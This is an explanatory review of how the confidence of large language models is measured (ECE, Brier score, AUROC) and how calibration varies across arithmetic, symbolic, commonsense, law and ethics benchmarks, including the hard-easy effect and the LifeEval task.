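# Calibration of large language models on commonsense, arithmetic, symbolic, ethics and professional-knowledge benchmarks

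## What calibration and failure prediction measure, and on which questions

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that answers a question by generating one token, or small piece of text, at a time. Its confidence in an answer is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. Calibration depends on the kind of question. Researchers measure it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They group benchmarks that require the same kind of thinking, such as arithmetic word problems or law questions, into task families.

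A user who knows only a model's overall accuracy cannot tell which of its answers to trust. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two hypothetical models that are each right 90% of the time. One gives its wrong answers low confidence, so its user can check those and rely on the rest. If the other gives every answer the same confidence, the user must check all of them or none.

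Calibration matters more when no person reads the answer. Software that plans, searches and acts on its own can use confidence to decide whether to go ahead, ask the user or stop, and an overconfident mistake at an early step carries into every later one. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses, including sending a hard question to a stronger model, declining to answer, calling in a human reviewer, and spending more computation only where it might help. Developers rarely publish calibration results, though. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some.

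### Two properties of a confidence score

If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The forecaster lacks failure prediction, also called discrimination, which is the ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Unlike calibration, it depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their values. An insurer estimating the cost of errors over ten thousand answers needs calibration, but a lawyer with time to check only three of twenty answers needs failure prediction to choose which three. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested the two separately across five task families.

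### The measures

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), takes the mean confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\right|$$

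Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. A score of zero is perfect. Many papers multiply the score by 100, so 6.4 in a table means 0.064. The score also depends on the choice of bins, which varies between papers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used ten equal bins and added an eleventh for confidence of exactly 1, which isolates answers given with complete certainty.

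A reliability diagram plots the same bins as points, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A point at (0.9, 0.6) means that answers with about 90% confidence were right only 60% of the time, so points below the diagonal show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence. A point that represents only three answers hardly matters, even if it is far from the diagonal, so it helps to know how many answers are in each bin. If nearly all the answers are in the highest-confidence bin, confidence can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

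ECE ignores the direction of the error. Overconfidence keeps it:

$$\text{overconfidence}=\text{mean confidence}-\text{accuracy}$$

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a negative value means underconfidence. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and found mean confidence of 88% against accuracy of 79%, an overconfidence of 0.09. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this measure. A model whose confidence is 0.2 too high on half its answers and 0.2 too low on the other half has an overconfidence of zero, but its ECE is 0.2 if the two halves fall into different bins. Overconfidence is never larger than ECE, and the two are equal when confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin.

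The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence $p_i$ and outcome $y_i$, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong answer adds 0.81. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared 15 models from 2025 and 2026 with that figure, and five scored worse.

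Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. It also rewards more than calibration. As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, it splits into three parts, and when all answers in a bin share one confidence value the split is exact:

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2-\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}(\text{acc}_m-\text{acc})^2+\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$$

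The first sum is the squared calibration error. The sum after the minus sign, called resolution, grows when accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The last term depends only on overall accuracy. It is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and about 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time. This makes Brier scores hard to compare across task families, since a model can be equally well calibrated on law and arithmetic but score worse on law because it makes more mistakes there.

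For failure prediction the standard measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}})$$

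An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and an AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence score than every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all does not change it. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC for this reason, since the confidence scores that models write out are often consistently too high or too low.

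For the same reason, a fix for ECE may not improve AUROC. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports on methods that lowered confidence across all questions. This brought mean confidence closer to accuracy and reduced ECE, but the methods still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

### GPT-4 and the uniform 100%

A result from Xiong and colleagues clearly shows the difference between calibration and failure prediction. They gave GPT-4 the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math, with a chain-of-thought prompt, which instructs the model to write out its reasoning steps before the answer. GPT-4 got 93.6% of the problems right and reported 100% confidence on every one.

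If a model gives 1,000 answers, all with confidence 1, and 936 are right, then all the answers fall in one bin with mean confidence 1 and accuracy 0.936. The ECE is 0.064, which is a good score. AUROC compares the confidence of each right answer with that of each wrong one. All 936 × 64 = 59,904 pairs are ties, and each tie counts as half, so AUROC is exactly 0.5. Despite the low ECE, a user can't use the confidence scores to tell which answers are wrong.

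The table shows GPT-4's answers alongside three invented patterns of confidence for the same 1,000 answers. The last two patterns split the answers into a group of 900, all right, and a group of 100, of which 36 are right and 64 are wrong.

| Confidence given | ECE | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every answer (GPT-4) | 0.064 | +0.064 | 0.064 | 0.50 |
| 93.6% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.50 |
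| 100% on the 900, 36% on the 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.98 |
| 50% on the 900, 18% on the 100 | 0.468 | −0.468 | 0.251 | 0.98 |

Giving every answer a confidence of 93.6%, equal to GPT-4's accuracy, produces a perfect ECE but doesn't help a user find errors. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this degenerate case as a reason to report both calibration and failure-prediction measures. If the confidence is instead 100% on 900 answers and 36% on the other 100, a user who checks only those 100 catches all 64 mistakes, while checking 100 answers at random would catch about six on average. Halving these confidence scores would make the ECE much worse, but the 100 doubtful answers would still rank lowest.

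GPT-4's low ECE also came largely from accuracy rising to match its stated confidence, and had little to do with how well it judged its own answers. Xiong and colleagues point out that step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy while stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%.

Some newer models do vary their confidence. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence levels and was right more often when its confidence was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and had the worst Brier score of the 15 models, 0.367.

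### Where the number comes from

Stated confidence, often called verbalized confidence in papers, is the confidence a model writes out when asked. In their basic prompt, Xiong and colleagues ask for an answer and a number from 0 to 100 that reflects how likely the answer is to be true. A typical reply is "3, 85%". On multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for each option and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to 1. The method requires only a single text reply, so it works with any chatbot, but the wording of the request can change the result. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that stated confidence conflates whether the model has an internal signal of its own uncertainty with whether its words convey that signal accurately.

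Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token at each step, so researchers can get this number without asking the model how confident it is. On a multiple-choice question, they can read off the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. For a longer answer, they can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, but this penalizes length because ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Taking the tenth root of that product brings it back to 0.9. They can also ignore the explanation and use only the tokens of the final result, such as the "35" after the word "Answer". Xiong and colleagues tried all three methods for longer answers.

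Token probability requires the model's weights or a provider that returns the probabilities, and companies that sell access to closed models often restrict those probabilities. A model can also give every token in a false statement a high probability when each word follows naturally from the ones before it, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from Xiong and colleagues.

Answer agreement, or consistency, is the share of repeated answers to one question that match the chosen answer. The researcher puts the question to the model $M$ times and counts:

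$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\text{number of repeated answers that match the chosen answer}}{M}$$

If four of five replies give 18 and one gives 20, the confidence in 18 is 0.8. The replies have to be able to differ, so Xiong and colleagues set the model's temperature, a parameter that controls the randomness of its output, to 0.7. They also tried rewording the question each time, and adding misleading hints to see whether the answer would change. Like stated confidence, agreement can be measured using only the model's text input and output, but generating five replies takes about five times as much computation as generating one. Five replies also allow only six confidence values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Measuring agreement also requires deciding whether two answers are the same, which is easy for a number or a letter and much harder for a paragraph.

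A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse, so a calibration figure means little unless the reader knows which source of confidence it measures. Researchers are still comparing these sources. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) scores token probabilities, confidence stated as a number, confidence stated in words, and repeated sampling on the same multiple-choice questions, using ECE, AUROC and the Brier score.

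### The task families and their benchmarks

Xiong and colleagues chose eight benchmarks from five families: commonsense, arithmetic, symbolic, professional knowledge and ethics. Three come from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks by many contributors, and are also in its harder subset, BIG-Bench Hard. Researchers often use the smaller BIG-Bench Hard versions, so the table gives both sizes. The chance level is the accuracy of random guessing.

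| Family | Benchmark | Questions | Answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | StrategyQA | 2,780 | Yes or no | 50% |
| Commonsense | Sports Understanding | 986 (250 in BIG-Bench Hard) | Plausible or not | 50% |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | 1,319 for testing, 7,473 for training | Number | Near 0 |
| Arithmetic | SVAMP | 1,000 | Number | Near 0 |
| Symbolic | Date Understanding | 369 (250 in BIG-Bench Hard) | Date | Near 0, higher where options are listed |
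| Symbolic | Object Counting | 1,000 (250 in BIG-Bench Hard) | Small whole number | Low |
| Professional knowledge | MMLU Professional Law | 1,534 for testing | One of four options | 25% |
| Ethics | MMLU Business Ethics | 100 for testing | One of four options | 25% |

*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a benchmark of questions like the one in the paper's title. Answering that question requires working out when Aristotle lived, when the laptop appeared, and which came first, although the question doesn't mention dates. The benchmark's questions average fewer than ten words and usually need about three steps. People with access to Wikipedia answered 87% of a sample correctly. Experts who reviewed 100 of the official answers agreed with 94, disagreed with two, and found the other four ambiguous or impossible to settle. "Commonsense" is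 a loose label for StrategyQA because many of the questions also require knowing a fact about history or biology.

In Sports Understanding, the model judges whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. In one item, João Moutinho catches a screen pass in the NFC championship. This is implausible because Moutinho is a Portuguese soccer player and the NFC championship is an American football game.

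A typical GSM8K problem is to find how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total if it needs two bolts of blue and half as much white. The answer is three. *Beyond Examples* (2024) reports that solutions take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. SVAMP problems are simpler. In one, a pack of DVDs costs $76 before a $25 discount, and the task is to find what the buyer pays.

The symbolic benchmarks test whether a model can follow rules over dates and lists. In one Date Understanding question from *PAL* (2022), a paper on models that solve problems by writing code, 2015 is 36 hours away and the model must give the date a week from today. It is noon on December 30, 2014, so the answer is January 6, 2015. An Object Counting question in *Corex* (2023), a paper on several models working together, lists ten kinds of fruit in different quantities, 15 pieces in all. Other Object Counting questions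 include objects that do not belong in the count. *RiOT* (2025) describes Object Counting as more a test of ignoring such distractors than of arithmetic.

The last two benchmarks are subjects within MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembling the questions from practice exams and other free sources. In one Professional Law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a warning sign, drives up the driveway toward a hermit's house and is injured when an explosive charge buried there goes off. The question asks whether he can recover damages. Each of the four options pairs a yes or no with a legal reason, so answering correctly requires knowing the reason as well as which side wins. The correct option is that he can recover if the hermit was responsible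 for the charge.

Business Ethics covers corporate responsibility, stakeholders and regulation. One item has three blanks to fill in a sentence about the moral case for corporate social responsibility, and the correct answers are "externalities", "power" and "mutual dependence". Answering it requires little moral judgment. It tests whether someone has learned the vocabulary of a business ethics course, so high confidence on such questions is weak evidence about confidence on real moral dilemmas.

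Answer format varies with question family in this selection, which complicates every comparison between families. Both commonsense benchmarks offer two possible answers, both arithmetic benchmarks require a number, and the law and ethics questions have four options. A weak model that gives 90% confidence to every answer can still get about 50% of yes/no questions right by guessing, so its overconfidence stays around 0.4. On GSM8K, its accuracy can drop almost to zero and its overconfidence can reach 0.9. This difference explains part of the very large calibration error on arithmetic that Xiong's team found in the weaker models of 2023.

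Current models have nearly solved at least five of the eight benchmarks. *Achieving >97% on GSM8K* (2024) reports reaching that accuracy with a prompting method, and SVAMP's problems are easier than GSM8K's. For the three BIG-bench tasks, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole and almost perfectly on many of its tasks, so they built a harder replacement. On Sports Understanding alone, the leaderboard *Common Sense Reasoning on BIG-bench (Sports Understanding)* lists 98% for Google's PaLM 2 in May 2023. StrategyQA has a lower ceiling because even a model that answers every question correctly will sometimes disagree with the official answer.

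Failure prediction is harder to measure when a model is highly accurate. A model that scores 97% on the GSM8K test set gets only about 40 answers wrong, and any AUROC for that model depends on those 40.

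## Stated confidence across the five task families

In 2023 language models still made many mistakes on all eight benchmarks, so there were more errors to detect with a confidence score. Xiong and colleagues tested five models on the benchmarks: OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, and Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot built on the first LLaMA. Their paper appeared at a conference in 2024, and later studies reuse its datasets and prompts.

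The main test used the basic prompt, which asked for an answer and a confidence and included the line "Only the answer and confidence, don't give me the explanation." That instruction matters most for arithmetic, because the model has to solve multi-step problems without writing out the steps. GPT-3.5 got 28% of GSM8K right this way, compared with about 80% when it could write out the steps.

| Family | Dataset | ECE, GPT-3.5 | ECE, GPT-4 | AUROC, GPT-3.5 | AUROC, GPT-4 |
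|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.310 | 0.650 | 0.810 |
| Arithmetic | SVAMP | 0.224 | 0.107 | 0.632 | 0.567 |
| Symbolic | Date Understanding | 0.470 | 0.180 | 0.570 | 0.680 |
| Symbolic | Object Counting | 0.471 | 0.268 | 0.541 | 0.520 |
| Commonsense | StrategyQA | 0.260 | 0.161 | 0.528 | 0.553 |
| Commonsense | Sports Understanding | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.432 | 0.600 |
| Professional knowledge | Professional Law | 0.443 | 0.173 | 0.505 | 0.609 |
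| Ethics | Business Ethics | 0.234 | 0.085 | 0.552 | 0.680 |
| | Mean | 0.377 | 0.180 | 0.551 | 0.627 |

GPT-4 had a lower ECE than GPT-3.5 on every dataset, and its mean ECE was less than half as large. Failure prediction improved much less. GPT-4's mean AUROC was only 0.627, and on Object Counting it was barely above chance. GPT-3.5's AUROC was below chance on Sports Understanding, where its wrong answers tended to have slightly higher confidence than its right ones.

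### How the families rank

GPT-4 has its worst ECE and its best AUROC on GSM8K. Its stated confidence was far too high there, but it was higher for right answers than for wrong ones more often than on any other dataset. On SVAMP, GPT-4 has its second-best ECE, but its AUROC ranks sixth of eight. The kind of question GPT-4 was most reliable on therefore depends on the metric, and only Business Ethics ranks near the top on both.

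GPT-4's calibration can also differ more between datasets in the same family than between families. Its average ECE per family ranges from 0.085 for ethics to 0.224 for symbolic tasks, a difference of 0.139, while GSM8K and SVAMP, both grade-school arithmetic datasets, differ by 0.203. The same holds for AUROC, where the family averages differ by at most 0.112 and the two arithmetic datasets by 0.243. A claim that GPT-4 is badly calibrated on arithmetic would therefore rest mostly on GSM8K, whose problems are harder to solve in one go than SVAMP's.

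The order of the datasets also depends on the model, although GSM8K had the worst ECE for all five models. Vicuna had its best ECE, 0.170, on Date Understanding, while GPT-3's ECE there was 0.821, almost as bad as on GSM8K. AUROC was highest on Business Ethics for GPT-3 and Vicuna, and on Date Understanding for LLaMA 2.

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reproduced only some of these rankings when it ran a near-identical plain request on seven of the eight datasets, leaving out SVAMP. GPT-4 again had its worst ECE on GSM8K (0.535), and its AUROC was again close to chance on Object Counting and StrategyQA. But its AUROC fell from 0.810 to 0.520 on GSM8K and from 0.680 to 0.505 on dates. On Business Ethics it rose from 0.680 to 0.841, though with only 100 questions that figure can vary widely by chance. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4, which may account for some of the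 difference. GSM8K's last place in calibration is much better supported than its first place in failure prediction, which rests on a single run.

All five models in the original study are obsolete, so its scores don't describe any system people should choose today. Later studies have confirmed its findings that models are generally overconfident and that their stated values cluster at a few high, round numbers, but not that calibration improves reliably with capability. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, mean ECE fell steadily from GPT-3 (0.520) to GPT-4 (0.180) as models became more accurate. But ffrench-Constant found no such pattern among newer models on *Confidence Bench*, which has 200 unpublished questions on spatial reasoning, high-precision mathematics, word lookup and things nobody can know. The most accurate model there was not the best calibrated. GSM8K also no longer ranks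 last, because that ranking depended on forbidding the model to write out its work.

### Round numbers between 80% and 100%

The stated confidence values hardly varied. Xiong and colleagues plotted them for four models on five datasets, one from each family. Most values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and the models gave many wrong answers with a stated confidence of exactly 100%.

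Adding GPT-3.5's ECE to its accuracy gives a rough estimate of its mean confidence on each dataset, provided the model was overconfident in every bin. By that estimate, its mean confidence was about 94% on GSM8K and on dates, 92% on StrategyQA, and 90% on law and on business ethics, while its accuracy on these datasets ranged from 28% to 67%. Confidence was nearly constant across the families, so the differences in ECE came almost entirely from differences in accuracy.

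Newer models still use a few confidence values most of the time. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions, and GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42%. Small models can be more extreme. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests of instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong.

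Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models imitate the way people talk about confidence. They draw on *Navigating the Grey Area*, in which Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted percentages in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. The counts spiked at 50%, 95% and 100%, with smaller peaks at the other multiples of five. People use round numbers when they don't know the exact value or don't need it, according to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025).

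Imitation seems a good explanation for the round numbers. Dai and Wang tested it by changing the scale. When they asked for a number from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of answers were still multiples of five, although only about a fifth of the numbers in that range are. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was 58% to 68%, and up to 21% of one model's answers fell well outside the permitted range. We would expect these answers if the models reproduce common numbers rather than measure their confidence against the scale.

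It is less clear that imitation explains why the numbers are so high. The Pile also has a spike at 50%, but the models of 2023 seldom gave that figure. People also seldom claim complete certainty in writing. *Navigating the Grey Area* sampled 100 uses of "100%" from a question-and-answer site and found 44 with a negation, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three that expressed full certainty. Ulmer and colleagues compared how often each percentage occurs in collections of text with how often commercial chatbots state it. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.06 and 0.47. This is a weak test because they could not tell whether the chatbots had trained on those texts, but it doesn't suggest straightforward copying.

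Training on human preferences may raise the confidence that models state. Developers often train a reward model, a program that scores replies the way human raters would, and then tune the chatbot to earn high scores. Ulmer and colleagues cite work in which reward models scored plain statements higher than hedged ones, and sometimes gave hedged ones negative scores. Tuning a chatbot on such scores rewards it for sounding sure.

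Two studies from 2026 looked more directly at where stated confidence comes from. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, used OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. For each test question they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence score. They then estimated how strongly each text had influenced the confidence the model gave. In OLMo2-13B the texts resembling the confidence request usually had more influence, which fits the imitation account. The texts resembling the question and answer won only 0.78 comparisons for every one they lost. In the smaller OLMo2-7B they won 1.42 for every loss, which doesn't fit that account. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied the internal activations of Google's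 Gemma and found that stated confidence reflects an evaluation of the answer that goes beyond token probabilities. This counts against pure imitation but doesn't rule imitation out, because a model could have some internal estimate of its accuracy and still report it through a handful of habitual numbers.

### Three other ways to ask

Xiong and colleagues also tried prompts modeled on how people check their own judgment. Besides asking for reasoning before the answer, they tested three.

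In self-probing, the model answers a question in one chat, then receives the question and answer in a new chat and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. The rationale is that people spot mistakes in other people's work more easily than in their own. With GPT-4, self-probing improved on the plain request more consistently across the five families than any other prompt, but it requires two runs per question.

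The multi-step prompt tells the model to break the problem into steps and give a confidence for each. The researcher multiplies them:

$$C_{\text{multi-step}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}C_i$$

Multiplying five step confidences of 95% gives 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so even a model that never states less than 95% can end up with a moderate score. But the product falls with every added step, whether or not the steps are doubtful. The fair comparison is with a prompt that asks for reasoning and a single confidence at the end, since both prompts let the model write out its work. Compared with that prompt, GPT-3.5's ECE improved from 0.37 to 0.27 on law and from 0.22 to 0.17 on StrategyQA, but worsened from 0.10 to 0.22 on GSM8K. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on dates and stayed at 0.49 on law.

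Top-K, which comes from a 2023 paper by Katherine Tian and colleagues, asks the model for its K best guesses and a probability for each. Listing alternative answers can lead the model to leave some probability for them. Top-K was the best of the prompts for GPT-3.5. The table compares it with the plain request and shows both values where the paper prints two different ones for the same result.

| Dataset | Accuracy, plain → top-K | ECE, plain → top-K | AUROC, plain → top-K |
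|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28% → 23% | 0.660 → 0.196 or 0.398 | 0.650 → 0.585 or 0.599 |
| Date Understanding | 47% → 33% | 0.470 → 0.261 or 0.401 | 0.570 or 0.65 → 0.742 or 0.763 |
| StrategyQA | 66% → 61% | 0.260 → 0.140 | 0.528 → 0.613 |
| Professional Law | 46% → 42% | 0.443 → 0.167 | 0.505 → 0.589 |
| Business Ethics | 67% → 67% | 0.234 → 0.124 | 0.552 → 0.733 |

ECE fell in every task family. On law it fell by more than half, but with an AUROC of 0.589, stated confidence is still little help in finding wrong answers. Failure prediction improved much more on dates and business ethics, and got slightly worse on GSM8K.

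Top-K must have lowered ECE by reducing stated confidence, because accuracy fell on four of the five datasets and didn't change on the fifth. Xiong and colleagues instead credit the improvement largely to higher accuracy, as they do for step-by-step reasoning. On law, an accuracy of 42.2% and an ECE of 0.167 imply a mean confidence of at most 59%, compared with roughly 90% under the plain request. Top-K made GPT-3.5 less overconfident on law without making it much better at identifying which answers were wrong.

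Telling a model to be careful has uneven effects. GPT-3.5's ECE was almost the same whether the prompt opened with "You are a cautious GPT" (0.281) or "You are a confident GPT" (0.274). But when Zhou, Jin and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to give low confidence on almost all answers, its mean confidence fell by 26 percentage points on GSM8K, 18 on law and 15 on Sports Understanding. Stated confidence therefore depends partly on the prompt's wording, and a comparison between task families holds only for the prompt that produced it.

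The benefits of top-K did not carry over to LLaMA 3, a later model with 70 billion parameters, released in 2024. Zhou, Jin and colleagues compared top-K with a prompt that asks for reasoning first. Averaged over the same five datasets, top-K raised ECE from 0.122 to 0.186 and lowered AUROC from 0.565 to 0.541. ECE barely changed on law, from 0.228 to 0.230, but doubled on dates, from 0.137 to 0.275.

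A newer variant of top-K requires the probabilities of the candidate answers to add up to 1. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which summarizes earlier experiments, this constraint lowered ECE and the Brier score on several datasets with a fixed set of possible answers, and smaller models improved more. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, it worsened both scores for Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model.

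## How task difficulty drives overconfidence

A model becomes more overconfident on harder tasks when its confidence falls less than its accuracy. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question. If it gets 95% right on an easy test, its overconfidence is 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, which is slight underconfidence. If it gets 50% right on a hard test, its overconfidence is 0.40. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. It occurs even if the model lowers its confidence from 92% to 80% as its accuracy drops from 95% to 50%, because overconfidence still rises from −0.03 to 0.30.

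GPT-3.5's stated confidence hardly varied between datasets. When a model's confidence is nearly constant, ranking task families by calibration is much the same as ranking them by accuracy.

### Regression to the mean

Researchers have long known about this effect in people. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people answering two-option general-knowledge questions were overconfident on sets where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets.

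The simplest explanation, according to Michael and colleagues, is regression to the mean, which doesn't require vanity or wishful thinking. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, an extreme value of one usually comes with a less extreme value of the other. Very tall fathers, for example, have tall sons, but on average the sons are closer to normal height. Confidence is imperfectly correlated with accuracy, so on a test with unusually low accuracy, confidence is usually low too, but not as low as accuracy, which makes it overconfidence. On a test with unusually high accuracy, the same effect produces underconfidence.

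Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, describe two further statistical causes, the end of the confidence scale and luck. Someone who is certain can err only by reporting less than 100%, which pushes confidence down on easy tests. Luck matters because a person who has a 75% chance on every question and always says 75% is perfectly calibrated, but on a 20-question test she may get 16 right and look underconfident, or 14 right and look overconfident. In data from their own laboratory, a straight-line fit showed overconfidence falling by 0.63 for each unit of accuracy. Correcting for scale ends and luck reduced that slope to 0.20, which they could not reliably distinguish from zero.

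Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect appears. Let $a$ be accuracy on a test and $c$ the mean confidence, and compare many tests:

$$\text{cov}(a,\,c-a)=\text{sd}(a)\,\bigl[\text{corr}(a,c)\,\text{sd}(c)-\text{sd}(a)\bigr]$$

The left side is the covariance between accuracy and overconfidence, which is negative when there is a hard-easy effect. This happens whenever the correlation times the spread of confidence is smaller than the spread of accuracy. A judge who ignores the questions always shows the effect, because her correlation is zero. So does a judge who is perfectly calibrated on every question, because luck makes her accuracy vary more than her confidence. A hard-easy effect in a language model is therefore weak evidence about how the model arrives at its confidence. The size of the effect is more informative,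 especially when luck can't contribute to it.

### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to an analysis plan in advance. They used six question sets. BoolQ has true-or-false trivia, SciQ has four-option science questions, and SAT-EN has reading questions from a college entrance test. LSAT-AR has logic puzzles from the law school entrance test, such as scheduling students' reports over three days under a list of conditions. In HaluEval, the model rates an answer supplied by the researchers, and about half of those answers are false. In LifeEval, the model predicts how long people will live.

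The models' overall overconfidence of 0.09 is an average over very different sets. This table shows the eleven models' average published results on each set.

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 96% | 91% | −0.05 |
| SAT-EN | 94% | 82% | −0.12 |
| BoolQ | 82% | 92% | +0.10 |
| LSAT-AR | 59% | 84% | +0.25 |
| LifeEval | 53% | 61% | +0.07 |
| HaluEval | 52% (fixed) | 69% | +0.17 |

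The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the others, so the overall figure depends partly on the mix of questions. With more reading questions and fewer logic puzzles, the same models could have looked underconfident overall. HaluEval is harder to compare with the other sets because the researchers chose how many of its answers were right. Overconfidence on HaluEval measures how readily a model accepts a false answer.

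The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 95% to 97% right, and their confidence averaged 94%. The other seven got 29% to 45% right but had a mean confidence of 78%, an overconfidence of 0.41. All eleven answered the same 86 puzzles, so how hard a question set is depends on the model. With 86 puzzles, chance typically shifts a model's accuracy by about five percentage points, far too little to explain the accuracy gap between the two groups.

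Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the Llama models tested, was slightly overconfident even on the easy sets. This fits earlier work summarized in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), in which larger models showed the human pattern and smaller ones were overconfident throughout. Models also differ on the same task. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions about code in 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated their performance, while stronger ones were better calibrated or even underconfident.

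### LifeEval: one task at many levels of difficulty

Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in much more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age that the person has lived to or beyond. The model guesses the age at death, then gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The difficulty ranges from guessing within 20 years for a man who has already reached 80, which is easy, to guessing within one year for a man of 25, which is nearly impossible.

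The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess $k$ and a range of $r$ years either side, it is

$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. The researchers compare stated confidence with this probability, so they don't need to observe any deaths. That removes the luck in Merkle's argument. A perfectly calibrated model would show no hard-easy effect at all on LifeEval.

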